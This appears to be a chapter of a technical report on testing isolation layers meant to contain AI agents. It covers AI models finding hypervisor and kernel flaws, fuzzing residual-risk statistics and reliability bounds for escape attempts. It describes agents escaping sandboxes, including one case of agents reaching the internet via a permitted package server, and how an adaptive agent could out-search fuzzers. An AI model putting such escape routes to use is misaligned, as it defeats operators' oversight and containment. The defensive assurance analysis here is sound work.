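Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's staff or outside researchers validated every one. Some were in projects that had been through millions of hours of fuzzing, and a few had gone undetected for decades. Anthropic attributes the results to the way the model reads code. It studies past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody corrected, and works out which input would break a particular piece of logic. The model also had fuzzers and debuggers, so an attacker can combine reading code with fuzzing it.

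Two months later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a program to give selected organizations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their software. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

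The FFmpeg case shows that a test can cover a line of code without exposing the flaw in it. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has tens of thousands of pieces, whereas ordinary video uses a handful. The same lines run either way, so coverage feedback does little to steer a fuzzer toward the larger number. Someone reading the code who notices that the program stores the number of pieces in too small a space can go straight to the input that breaks it.

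Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed this flaw. They don't consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to do much with it. They found it and several others in a few hundred runs, for about $10,000. The OpenBSD search took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. They also gave the model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. The model produced 595 of the less serious crashes and took full control of ten fully patched targets.

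Their most relevant result for containment is a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that companies were using in production. The monitor's developers had written it in a language designed to prevent memory errors, but such a program still needs some unprotected code to deal with hardware. A hostile guest could use the flaw to write to the host program's memory. The model couldn't use it to take over the host, but Carlini and colleagues say that disrupting the host would be easy. That counts as an escape under the broad definition. This flaw and the ones that Trail of Bits' agent found in QEMU show that AI models can find new flaws in isolation layers as well as in the software that runs inside them.

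By the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% of these as real and 62.4% as high or critical. After testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

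Other groups had similar results with Linux. *VEGA* (Tan, 2026) reported that an auditing tool built on a language model had found hundreds of valid bugs in the kernel since February, even though syzbot had been fuzzing it continuously for years. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) described a rise from about 500 vulnerabilities per kernel release to nearly 2,000. TechSpot (2026) linked part of the surge to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the ability to find these bugs isn't limited to one developer's restricted model.

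Not all of these bugs would help an agent escape. According to a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) on sorting through more than 1,000 kernel bugs, reports can be duplicates, false positives or impossible to trigger under the stated conditions. Some also require privileges that a contained program wouldn't have. But an operator whose containers share the host's kernel can no longer treat years of public fuzzing as a sign that few flaws remain.

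### How large the gain was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure how much models had improved at finding flaws. Among 21 major organizations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if given as many runs. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented.

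Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, suggest the same thing. After its maintainers had already used several AI code scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

This uncertainty matters much more for judging Anthropic's model than for judging a sandbox. If older and cheaper models can also find flaws that fuzzers miss, more attackers can find them. The curl result is good news for defenders because it suggests that a search with AI tools leaves fewer flaws for the next AI tool to find. It is also a reason to ask which kinds of tool have examined a layer, as well as for how many hours. A hypervisor with ten years of fuzzing and no AI review may have a backlog of flaws that curl no longer has.

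### Flaws that cause no crash

A fuzzer can only report failures that its detectors recognize. It works well for memory errors because the same rule applies in every program, that code must not access memory that isn't allocated to it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason. They reported 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found with the help of a memory-error detector, and all 112 were real.

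Logic errors break rules specific to a particular program. A permission check that approves the wrong user still runs normally and leaves memory intact. Anthropic's May update includes an example from wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could run a fake bank site that looks genuine. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so to catch the error, a fuzzer would need a check that distinguishes genuine certificates from forged ones.

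Many possible escapes cause no memory errors. At OpenAI, the agents reached the internet through a package server they had permission to use, so a detector for memory errors would not have raised an alarm. Nor would it flag a shared folder that lets a program write outside it, or an access token that works on too many projects. A fuzzer might trigger such an escape thousands of times and record each one as a normal result.

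Testers can build some of these rules into a fuzzer by writing down a property that should always hold, such as "no write may land outside the shared folder", and having the test stop whenever the program violates it. Google's developers are working on KFuzzTest, a framework for running tests of this kind on individual functions in the Linux kernel. For a sandbox, a tester can place marker files outside the boundary and record every outgoing connection. If a marker changes or an unexpected connection appears, the test has failed, even if nothing crashed. These checks catch only the effects that testers thought to watch for.

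### Choosing tools for a sandbox

The operator of the coding agent in the invented example could go through the list of reachable interfaces and ask what each test would fail to detect.

| Interface | Failures that standard detectors recognize | Failures that need another check |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Memory errors, deadlocks and hangs in the kernel | A call that succeeds when the kernel should have refused it |
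| Virtual devices | Crashes and memory errors in the virtual machine monitor | Another customer's data in a normal-looking reply |
| Shared folder | Crashes in the file-sharing service | A write that lands outside the folder |
| Package mirror | Crashes in the server | A request that the mirror passes on to a forbidden address |
| Access token | None | Access to a project outside the current task |

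Fuzzing is a strong test for the first two rows if the fuzzer can reach the interface from the agent's side and the testers have built the target with sanitizers. It's a weaker test for the shared folder and the mirror because their worst failures may look like successful operations. An operator will learn more about the token by briefly trying it on other projects than by fuzzing it at length.

Testers can also check a fuzzer against known flaws before relying on it. Google's test suite contains old versions of programs with known vulnerabilities. In Böhme and Falk's runs, LibFuzzer found one of these vulnerabilities within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but never found two others in six hours. An operator can do the same check with an old version of the hypervisor whose flaws are public. If the fuzzer can't find any of those flaws, finding none in the current version is little evidence that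 none exist. Coverage reports can also show whether the fuzzer ever reached the code in question.

Even a short fuzzing campaign is worthwhile on an interface that nobody has fuzzed before, because the common flaws turn up early. A new proxy or logging service may therefore deserve the next day of testing more than a hypervisor that has already had years of it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* treats this as a business decision and weighs the cost of each further round of fuzzing against the cost of the vulnerabilities it would prevent. Once the curve of flaws found over time flattens, doubling the number of machines finds few more of the flaws that the tool is good at finding. The same money may be better spent on a different kind of search, such as a code review by an AI model at least as capable as the agent inside the sandbox.

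The record of a fuzzing campaign should list the number of inputs sent to each interface and the kinds of failure the tool could recognize. For example, ten billion inputs to a virtual disk, run with detectors for memory errors, test the disk code only for memory errors and provide no evidence about the shared folder.

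## Estimating the risk left when fuzzing finds nothing

Suppose the operator in the invented example fuzzes the virtual disk with a billion inputs and no detector reports a failure. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none.

A billion clean inputs are still better evidence than a thousand, but how much better depends on what they did inside the program. If the fuzzer was still reaching new code in its last few minutes, there is probably more code to reach, and some of it may be faulty. If nearly every input had long been repeating what earlier inputs did, the next one will probably do the same. Ecologists have methods for estimating that probability.

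### Inputs as samples, code as species

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rain forest, so they judge how much a survey has missed by looking at how many species turned up only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", applies the same reasoning to fuzzing. A million samples take only a few minutes in fuzzing, whereas in one rain forest survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and similar animals, from 6,144 species, in about half a hectare.

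As in Böhme and Falk's model, each input is like a captured animal, but the tester chooses what counts as a species, and it doesn't have to be a flaw. A species can be the path an input takes through the code, in which case each input belongs to exactly one, or a single block of code, in which case an input belongs to many.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen in the campaign. Residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a flaw. To connect the two, Böhme labels each input both by its path and by whether it crashed the program. In a campaign without crashes, every crashing species is still undiscovered. An input that reveals a flaw would therefore count as a discovery, even if it followed a path that the fuzzer had already taken a million times. Many other discoveries would be harmless, so

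residual risk ≤ discovery probability

The bound covers only flaws that the detectors recognize. It also requires that the same input always has the same effect, but a virtual machine monitor may respond differently to the same input depending on timing or earlier commands. Böhme addresses this by treating the timing and the starting state as part of the input, so the fuzzer has to vary them too.

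### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody knows the true discovery probability, but a formula that Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes estimates it from the campaign itself:

estimated discovery probability = f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of singletons, which are species seen exactly once. An input whose species is a singleton would have been a discovery for someone who had run only the other inputs, because none of them showed that species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so the same fraction should be a good guess at how often one more input would reveal a new species.

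If the billion inputs to the virtual disk produced 20 paths that the fuzzer took only once, the estimate is 20 divided by a billion, or 2 in 100 million. At that rate, the next new path would take about 50 million inputs on average, or about 14 hours at 1,000 inputs per second. Most new paths are harmless, so the chance of a flaw is probably much lower, but the formula doesn't show by how much. If the operator uses 2 in 100 million as an upper limit on p, the upper limit on the chance of an escape reaches 1% after about 500,000 inputs of the same kind, which the agent could send in about eight minutes.

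The estimate is also uncertain, because another campaign of the same length might easily have produced 12 singletons or 28. Böhme cites a proof that the average squared error of the estimate is below 1/n, but for a billion inputs this allows a typical error of about 3 in 100,000, more than a thousand times the estimate. Experiments therefore have to show whether the formula is accurate for such small probabilities.

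### A week of fuzzing an image library

Böhme's main example is a campaign against libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week with a detector for memory errors.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
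| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

After 24 hours of fuzzing, the estimated chance of a discovery was about a ninth of what it had been after 12 hours. A tester who watched only the time since the last new path would have thought the fuzzer was doing better at 24 hours. The time between discoveries is a poor guide because it can change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

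The last row of the table needs more caution than the others. It comes from a second formula, which estimates the number of undiscovered species from the singletons and the species seen twice (f₂):

undiscovered species ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

After 24 hours, this formula gives an estimate of about 107 undiscovered paths. The fuzzer found nearly 300 more over the next six days, for a total of 5,392. Böhme explains that the formula gives only a lower bound unless the rarest species are about equally rare. Estimating how many things remain undiscovered is harder than estimating how soon the next one will turn up.

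Böhme also ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. The estimated discovery probabilities differed more than a thousandfold between programs, but estimates for the same program were within a factor of ten of each other. An operator therefore can't use one program's estimate for another.

One campaign in that experiment shows how the estimates can mislead. It had found about 2,000 paths and seemed almost finished, but after about 65 hours the count jumped to 2,500. Jumps like this happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a particular value that lets it reach a whole section of the program. Böhme compares the problem to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, where many species live that exist nowhere else. The rare species in other forests provide no evidence of these. Similarly, a virtual device that accepts most commands only after a precise setup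 sequence could look thoroughly tested even if the fuzzer never completed the setup.

### Why a fuzzer that learns is harder to measure

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the odds stay the same throughout the campaign, which is true for a black-box fuzzer. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes the odds whenever it saves an input that reached new code, because mutating that input makes nearby code easier to reach. Statisticians call this adaptive bias.

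In the four-byte check described earlier, a guess's chance of success rises from 1 in 4.3 billion to 1 in 256 once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes. Singletons from early in the campaign reflect the old odds, so an estimate of the remaining risk based on them can be far too low.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposed two corrections. The "reset" estimator counts singletons only from the period since the fuzzer last saved new inputs. The "mean local" estimator keeps a separate record for each saved input, estimates the chance that mutating it will lead to a discovery, and averages those chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

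In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) measured both corrections on eight programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each. The reset estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. The mean local estimates were too high by a factor of about 70, partly because the method assumes a high chance of discovery for saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't mutated yet. For an assurance claim, an overestimate is much less harmful because it makes the claim weaker than necessary, whereas an underestimate could make a dangerous layer look safe.

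The true discovery probability in these campaigns averaged between about 0.1% and 10%. It should be far lower for a hypervisor that has been fuzzed for years, so the experiment doesn't show how well either correction would work there.

Other researchers have tried to predict how fast a campaign will find new code, which would help an operator decide whether to fuzz for another month. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffle the order of the results within stretches of a campaign, so that each stretch resembles a campaign with fixed odds. They estimate the rate of discovery from each shuffled stretch, plot the estimates against time on logarithmic scales, and extend the best-fitting straight line.

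The researchers tested this on five programs, running 30 week-long campaigns on each. An older method that ignores adaptive bias usually predicted too few discoveries. The new predictions were at least ten times closer to the truth for four of the programs, but mostly no better for the fifth, a tool called readelf. The researchers also predicted when discoveries would slow to a chosen rate. At the predicted time, the actual rate was typically between 1.4 and 2.4 times the target, depending on the program. That is accurate enough to plan a budget if the operator allows for discoveries continuing longer than predicted.

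### Counting inputs instead of blocks of code

The 20 singletons in the virtual disk example were paths, and each input takes only one path. Many fuzzers record blocks of code instead, and a single input can run through thousands of them. With blocks, dividing the number of singletons by the number of inputs estimates how many new blocks the next input will reach on average, which can be far higher than the probability that it reaches any new block.

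Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that has a rarely used section where paths are about 1,000 blocks long. After 99 inputs, the fuzzer has seen four blocks exactly once, so the estimate is 4 ÷ 99, or 0.04. The 100th input is the first to enter the rare section. It raises the number of blocks seen exactly once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The formula treats those blocks as about a thousand independent discoveries, but they came together because an input that enters that section has to pass through most of them.

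Lee and Böhme presented their remedy at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. They count inputs instead of blocks:

estimated discovery probability = inputs that reached at least one singleton ÷ n

In the imaginary program, this estimate rises only from 2 ÷ 99 to 3 ÷ 100. If just three inputs had together reached all 20 singletons in the virtual disk example, the estimate would be 3 in a billion instead of 20 in a billion. The expected wait for the next discovery would grow from 50 million inputs to about 333 million.

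The idea comes from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who studied a form of Chinese poetry in which certain characters tend to appear together. Applying it directly would require recording every block that each input reached, which is far too much data for a campaign with billions of inputs. Lee and Böhme store only groups of singletons that first appeared together, and discard a group once the fuzzer has reached all of its blocks again. They also leave out blocks that always give the same information as a neighboring block, which removed 43% of the blocks on average.

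They tested the new estimate on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard set of fuzzing targets. The programs include a database, a compression library and several libraries that read images, fonts and structured text. For the main test they switched off coverage guidance so that the odds stayed fixed. To find the true discovery probability at any moment, they ran as many more inputs as they had already run and counted how many reached something new.

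In one campaign on the font library FreeType, the fuzzer had 425 singletons after 24 hours, all of them from 59 inputs. It then ran as many more inputs as it had in those 24 hours, and 58 of them reached something new. The new method, which counts the 59 inputs, was almost exactly right, while the old one, which counts the 425 singletons, was about seven times too high.

Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old method's. The difference matters most when a tester wants to stop at a chosen level of risk. For the database SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the old one after almost six hours. But the new method hardly improved on the old one for libpng, an image library, and both were badly wrong for libpcap, a library for capturing network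 traffic.

For fuzzing with coverage guidance, Lee and Böhme combined their method with the mean local estimator, which reduced the average overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33. The combination made no difference for the compression library zlib, where both estimates were more than 7,000 times too high.

The researchers also checked the estimates against real bugs, using old versions of four programs in which a fuzzer can find bugs within a day. Depending on the program, the old estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times higher than the true chance of finding a bug, and the new one was about 40 to 350 times higher. Most of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because most new code contains no bug.

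Lee and Böhme want to avoid wasting computing time on unnecessary tests. For an operator who has to defend an assurance claim, an estimate that is too low is the greater danger, and even a more accurate method will sometimes produce one. In the FreeType campaign, the new method counted 57 inputs after one hour, but 61 inputs in the next batch made discoveries. A shortfall of that size is harmless if the operator adds a margin. A bigger concern is that none of the programs in these studies was an isolation layer. Most of them read a file and stop, whereas a hypervisor runs for months and keeps state from earlier commands.

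### How much of the code a fuzzer can reach

Suppose the fuzzer has covered 60% of the code for the virtual disk. The campaign may be almost finished if no input the fuzzer can generate would reach the rest, but a large part of the work remains if the rest is reachable. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. The operator therefore needs to know whether the remaining code is reachable, but no method can determine this for every program by analyzing its code. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) gives this as the reason testers often rely on statistical estimates.

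Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that those estimates tend to be too low (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, workshop paper, NDSS security conference, February 2026). Underestimating the total makes a campaign look more complete than it is, as happened with libjpeg-turbo after 24 hours.

Attanayake and colleagues suspect that adaptive bias is the cause. Their paper describes a plan for testing this but reports no results. They want to check a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once there are as many species seen twice as species seen once (singletons). According to the rule, there are from then on no more undiscovered species than singletons. The rule has been proved for the case where every species is equally likely, which is far from true of real code. After 24 hours, the libjpeg-turbo campaign had not reached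 the rule's threshold, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

The researchers will fuzz real programs with and without coverage guidance and see whether the estimates agree when the rule is met. They will also generate ten artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable, and compare 12 different formulas with the true totals. They will run 30 campaigns of at least a week on each program. The comparison with true totals matters more for an assurance claim, because two estimates can agree and both be wrong. Until there are results, an operator should treat "98% of reachable code covered" as the most favorable reading of the data.

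### Spring's objection

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities it hasn't found. Spring imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours without finding any, and asks what that shows about how many remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and checking how many fish appear in both, but Spring gives two reasons why this doesn't work for vulnerabilities. Testers often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, so they can't reliably count the vulnerabilities that appear in both samples. The method also requires the two samples to be independent, and fuzzing results aren't.

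A more general argument from the theory of computing supports this. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop running. Spring argues that a general method for identifying every insecure state of every program would also solve that problem, so no such method can exist. Real computers have limited memory, but Spring calculates that the number of possible states of a program using 3.5 gigabytes has more than eight billion digits, which is far too many states to check. Spring concludes that there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and recommends putting effort into fast patching and into systems that can withstand attacks.

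Böhme's framework handles part of this well. A campaign that found no crashes has none to sort, and the fuzzer can check automatically whether two inputs took the same path. The framework also works without a count of the remaining flaws, because the discovery probability limits their combined chance of turning up. If a program had infinitely many flaws, the first with a one in two trillion chance of turning up per input and each later one with half the chance of the one before, their combined chance would still be only one in a trillion. Estimating this probability therefore doesn't require a complete list of flaws, which Spring's argument from computing theory rules out.

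Spring's point about independence is harder to answer. It doesn't apply to a black-box fuzzer that draws every input the same way, but it does apply to the coverage-guided fuzzers that most testers use. The corrections for adaptive bias are meant to address this, but their estimates are still off by a factor of 30 to several thousand. Spring is also right about counting. The formula for undiscovered species gives a lower bound, and fuzzing can't give an operator an upper limit on the number of flaws.

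### The fuzzer's inputs and the agent's

Even a perfect estimate of the discovery probability would apply only to the fuzzer that produced it. Böhme states that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. If the fuzzer never generates an input longer than one megabyte, the estimate doesn't cover a flaw that takes a two-megabyte input to trigger. The estimate also depends on how often the fuzzer generates each kind of input.

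Even a correct estimate of how often a fuzzer would reach untested behavior does not limit an agent's chance of success, because the agent chooses its inputs differently. Suppose each fuzzer input has a 2 in 100 million chance of reaching any untested behavior in the virtual disk. An agent reads the disk's source code, notices an unusual sequence of commands that looks badly handled, and tries that sequence in one of every 1,000 inputs. If the fuzzer never tried it, the agent reaches untested behavior at least 50,000 times as often as the fuzzer would.

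Testers can record what ordinary users do and generate test inputs in the same proportions, so that Böhme's framework gives estimates that apply to normal use. This works because ordinary users don't change their habits to find bugs. An adaptive adversary does, so a record of one agent's attempts may be a poor guide to what the same agent will try after a hundred failures, or to what a newer model will try first.

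A coverage-guided fuzzer adapts only to which inputs reached new code, and the resulting adaptive bias is enough to make the simple estimate unreliable. An agent can also learn from error messages, published patches and the source code, so the estimate could be even less reliable for an agent. A low discovery probability limits what the agent could achieve by running the same fuzzer from the same starting point, but not what it could achieve by working out which inputs the fuzzer was unlikely to try.

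## Working out how much testing a number of attempts demands

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear reactors can calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure from the number of tests run without a failure. Their methods assume that real use resembles the tests. An agent can break that assumption, but the calculation is easier to follow if we first assume it holds.

This example uses the assurance claim that a million attempts have at most a 1% chance of causing an escape. As calculated earlier, the claim holds only if the per-attempt escape probability p is at most about one in 100 million.

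### The rule of three

If each of n independent tests has probability p of causing an escape, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. A clean result is therefore unlikely if p is large. Statisticians set aside every value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

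because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. This is the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

To bring 3/n down to one in 100 million, the testers need 300 million clean tests, or 300 for every attempt the agent could make. At 99% confidence they need 460 for every attempt.

Nuclear engineers already use this reasoning. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Testers ran it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. By the rule above, 5,000 tests without a failure support that claim with about 99% confidence.

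Bishop and Povyakalo also list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sets for the calculation. The tests must have the same mix of inputs as real use, they must be independent, every failure must be detected, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures. A reactor's shutdown system fits these conditions well, because it resets after each shutdown and should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency. A hypervisor fits them less well, because it keeps state from earlier commands and some escapes look like normal operation.

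The 95% means that a layer worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the tests, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. If a company ran this test on 100 layers that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass.

Whether anyone can afford 300 million tests depends on the unit of attempt. With the speeds and prices used earlier, the cost looks like this:

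| Unit of attempt | What 300 million tests would take |
|---|---|
| Input | 3.5 days on one machine at 1,000 inputs per second |
| Command | 95 years on one machine at ten seconds each, and 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Run | About $300 million at $1 each |

In the invented example, a budget of 21,600 runs requires about 6.5 million test runs, which would cost about $6.5 million. A budget of 156 billion inputs requires 47 trillion test inputs, about what OSS-Fuzz processed every five days in 2017. Both totals are large, but a big cloud company could reach them.

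### The odds of surviving more attempts

An operator usually wants to know the chance of an escape, but the rule of three gives only a limit on p. Bayesian statistics gives that chance directly but requires an extra assumption, called a prior, which is the operator's belief about p before any testing. The test results then update the prior.

The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance that n tests all pass is 1/(n + 1). The chance that n tests and then N attempts all pass without an escape is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

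chance of surviving N attempts after n clean tests = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

After a million clean tests, containment has about even odds of holding through a million attempts. For a 99% chance, the operator needs about 99 million clean tests, or 99 per attempt. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same even odds for running time. Software that has run for a certain period without failing has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again.

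The Bayesian formula requires a third as much testing because it averages over every value of p that remains plausible, while the rule of three uses the highest value the tests haven't ruled out. After 99 million clean tests, the chance of an escape could still be as high as 3% under the rule of three. After 300 million, the Bayesian formula would put the chance at 0.3%.

The prior can matter far more than the tests, however. After 1,000 clean tests, the formula gives a layer a 0.1% chance of surviving a million attempts. If the operator instead starts with a 50% probability that the layer has no reachable flaw, and spreads the other 50% evenly over p as before, the same tests give a 99.9% chance.

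The layer itself has not changed. Spreading belief evenly across the possible values of p puts almost all of it on large values, which 1,000 tests would nearly always expose, so a clean result leaves a perfect layer as the only likely explanation. An operator who reports a Bayesian figure should therefore report the prior too. A prior that gives even odds of perfection would be hard to defend for a virtual machine monitor like QEMU, given how quickly Trail of Bits' agent found new flaws in it.

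Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a more careful prior. In their example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance before any testing. The tests raise that to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the prior.

### Where aircraft engineers got stuck

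Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years, to be 50% confident of another billion hours without failure.

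Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that might supply the missing confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all of its previous n products, for example, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A good record, a careful design and a long test together justify more confidence than any one of them, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They concluded that even if engineers built a system this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

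Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same view by calculating how long the tests would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for a failure.

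Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions of a program. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten tests per second.

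Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but allow fast testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet the aircraft requirement, while one that gets one input a month needs 16 days. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, because nobody can slow down an aircraft's controls.

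An operator can reduce the number of test machines needed by slowing down the agent. If each copy of the agent sends inputs as fast as a test machine can, 300 tests per attempt require 300 machines per copy, running for as long as the copy does. If each copy is limited to ten inputs per second and each machine can test 1,000 per second, three machines per copy are enough.

The million-attempt case is also much easier than the aircraft one. Butler and Finelli's flight computer was allowed to fail on no more than one input in 360 trillion, while the limit for a million attempts is one in 100 million. But the invented example's full budget of inputs requires a failure rate of no more than one in 15 trillion, which is much closer to the aircraft figure.

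British nuclear regulators dealt with the difficulty by limiting how reliable anyone could claim safety-critical software to be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the regulators' guidelines said that nobody should assume a chance of failure lower than one in 10,000 per demand. Under a rule like that, an isolation layer could support only about 100 attempts if the total risk of failure had to stay within 1%. Allowing more attempts at that risk would require something besides that layer.

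### When testers find flaws and fix them

The rule of three applies only to software that has passed every test in its present form. A team that finds a flaw and fixes it has new software and, strictly speaking, must restart its count of tests from zero. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) describes a way to give credit for the testing done before a fix.

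Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives a short derivation. Take one flaw that a fraction λ of inputs would trigger. For it to cause a failure just after t tests, all t tests must miss it and the next input must hit it. The chance of that is

λ × (1 − λ)^t

If λ is large, the tests have almost certainly found the flaw already. If λ is tiny, the next input is very unlikely to trigger it. The worst value is in between, at λ = 1/(t + 1), where the chance is just under 1/(e × t), with e about 2.718. Nobody has to know λ, because no other value does worse. If the software started with F flaws, the worst cases add up to

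failure rate after t tests ≤ F / (e × t)

Multiplying this by a million attempts gives the highest expected number of escapes. With ten flaws at the start, keeping that number to 0.01 takes about 370 million tests, or 370 per attempt. The chance of at least one escape is then at most 1%. Bishop and Bloomfield later extended the theory in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* to give the worst-case chance of getting through a further period without a failure.

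The derivation assumes that testers notice every failure and correct it at once, that each fix leaves the other flaws unchanged, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. The assumption about fixes is the least reliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that running the software for a long time afterward seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

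The bound also needs a value for F, the number of flaws at release. Bishop cites several ways to estimate it, but as Spring's objection showed, fuzzing can't give an upper limit. The testing needed rises in proportion to F, from 37 tests per attempt for a layer with one flaw to 37,000 for a layer with 1,000. An ordinary container exposes much of a kernel in which people have published thousands of flaws in two years, so an estimate of ten would be far too low.

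Records of real systems also point to slow progress. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failures from a command and control system and found that total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

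### Anderson's attacker and defender

Large numbers of very rare faults put a defender at a disadvantage. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrated this with an imaginary product that has a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with a day job tests it for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, and benefits from ten million hours of testing a year.

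With a million bugs to find, one turns up about every 1,000 hours of testing, so the attacker finds about one a year. The defender finds about 10,000 a year, which is 1% of the million, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug despite doing 10,000 times as much testing.

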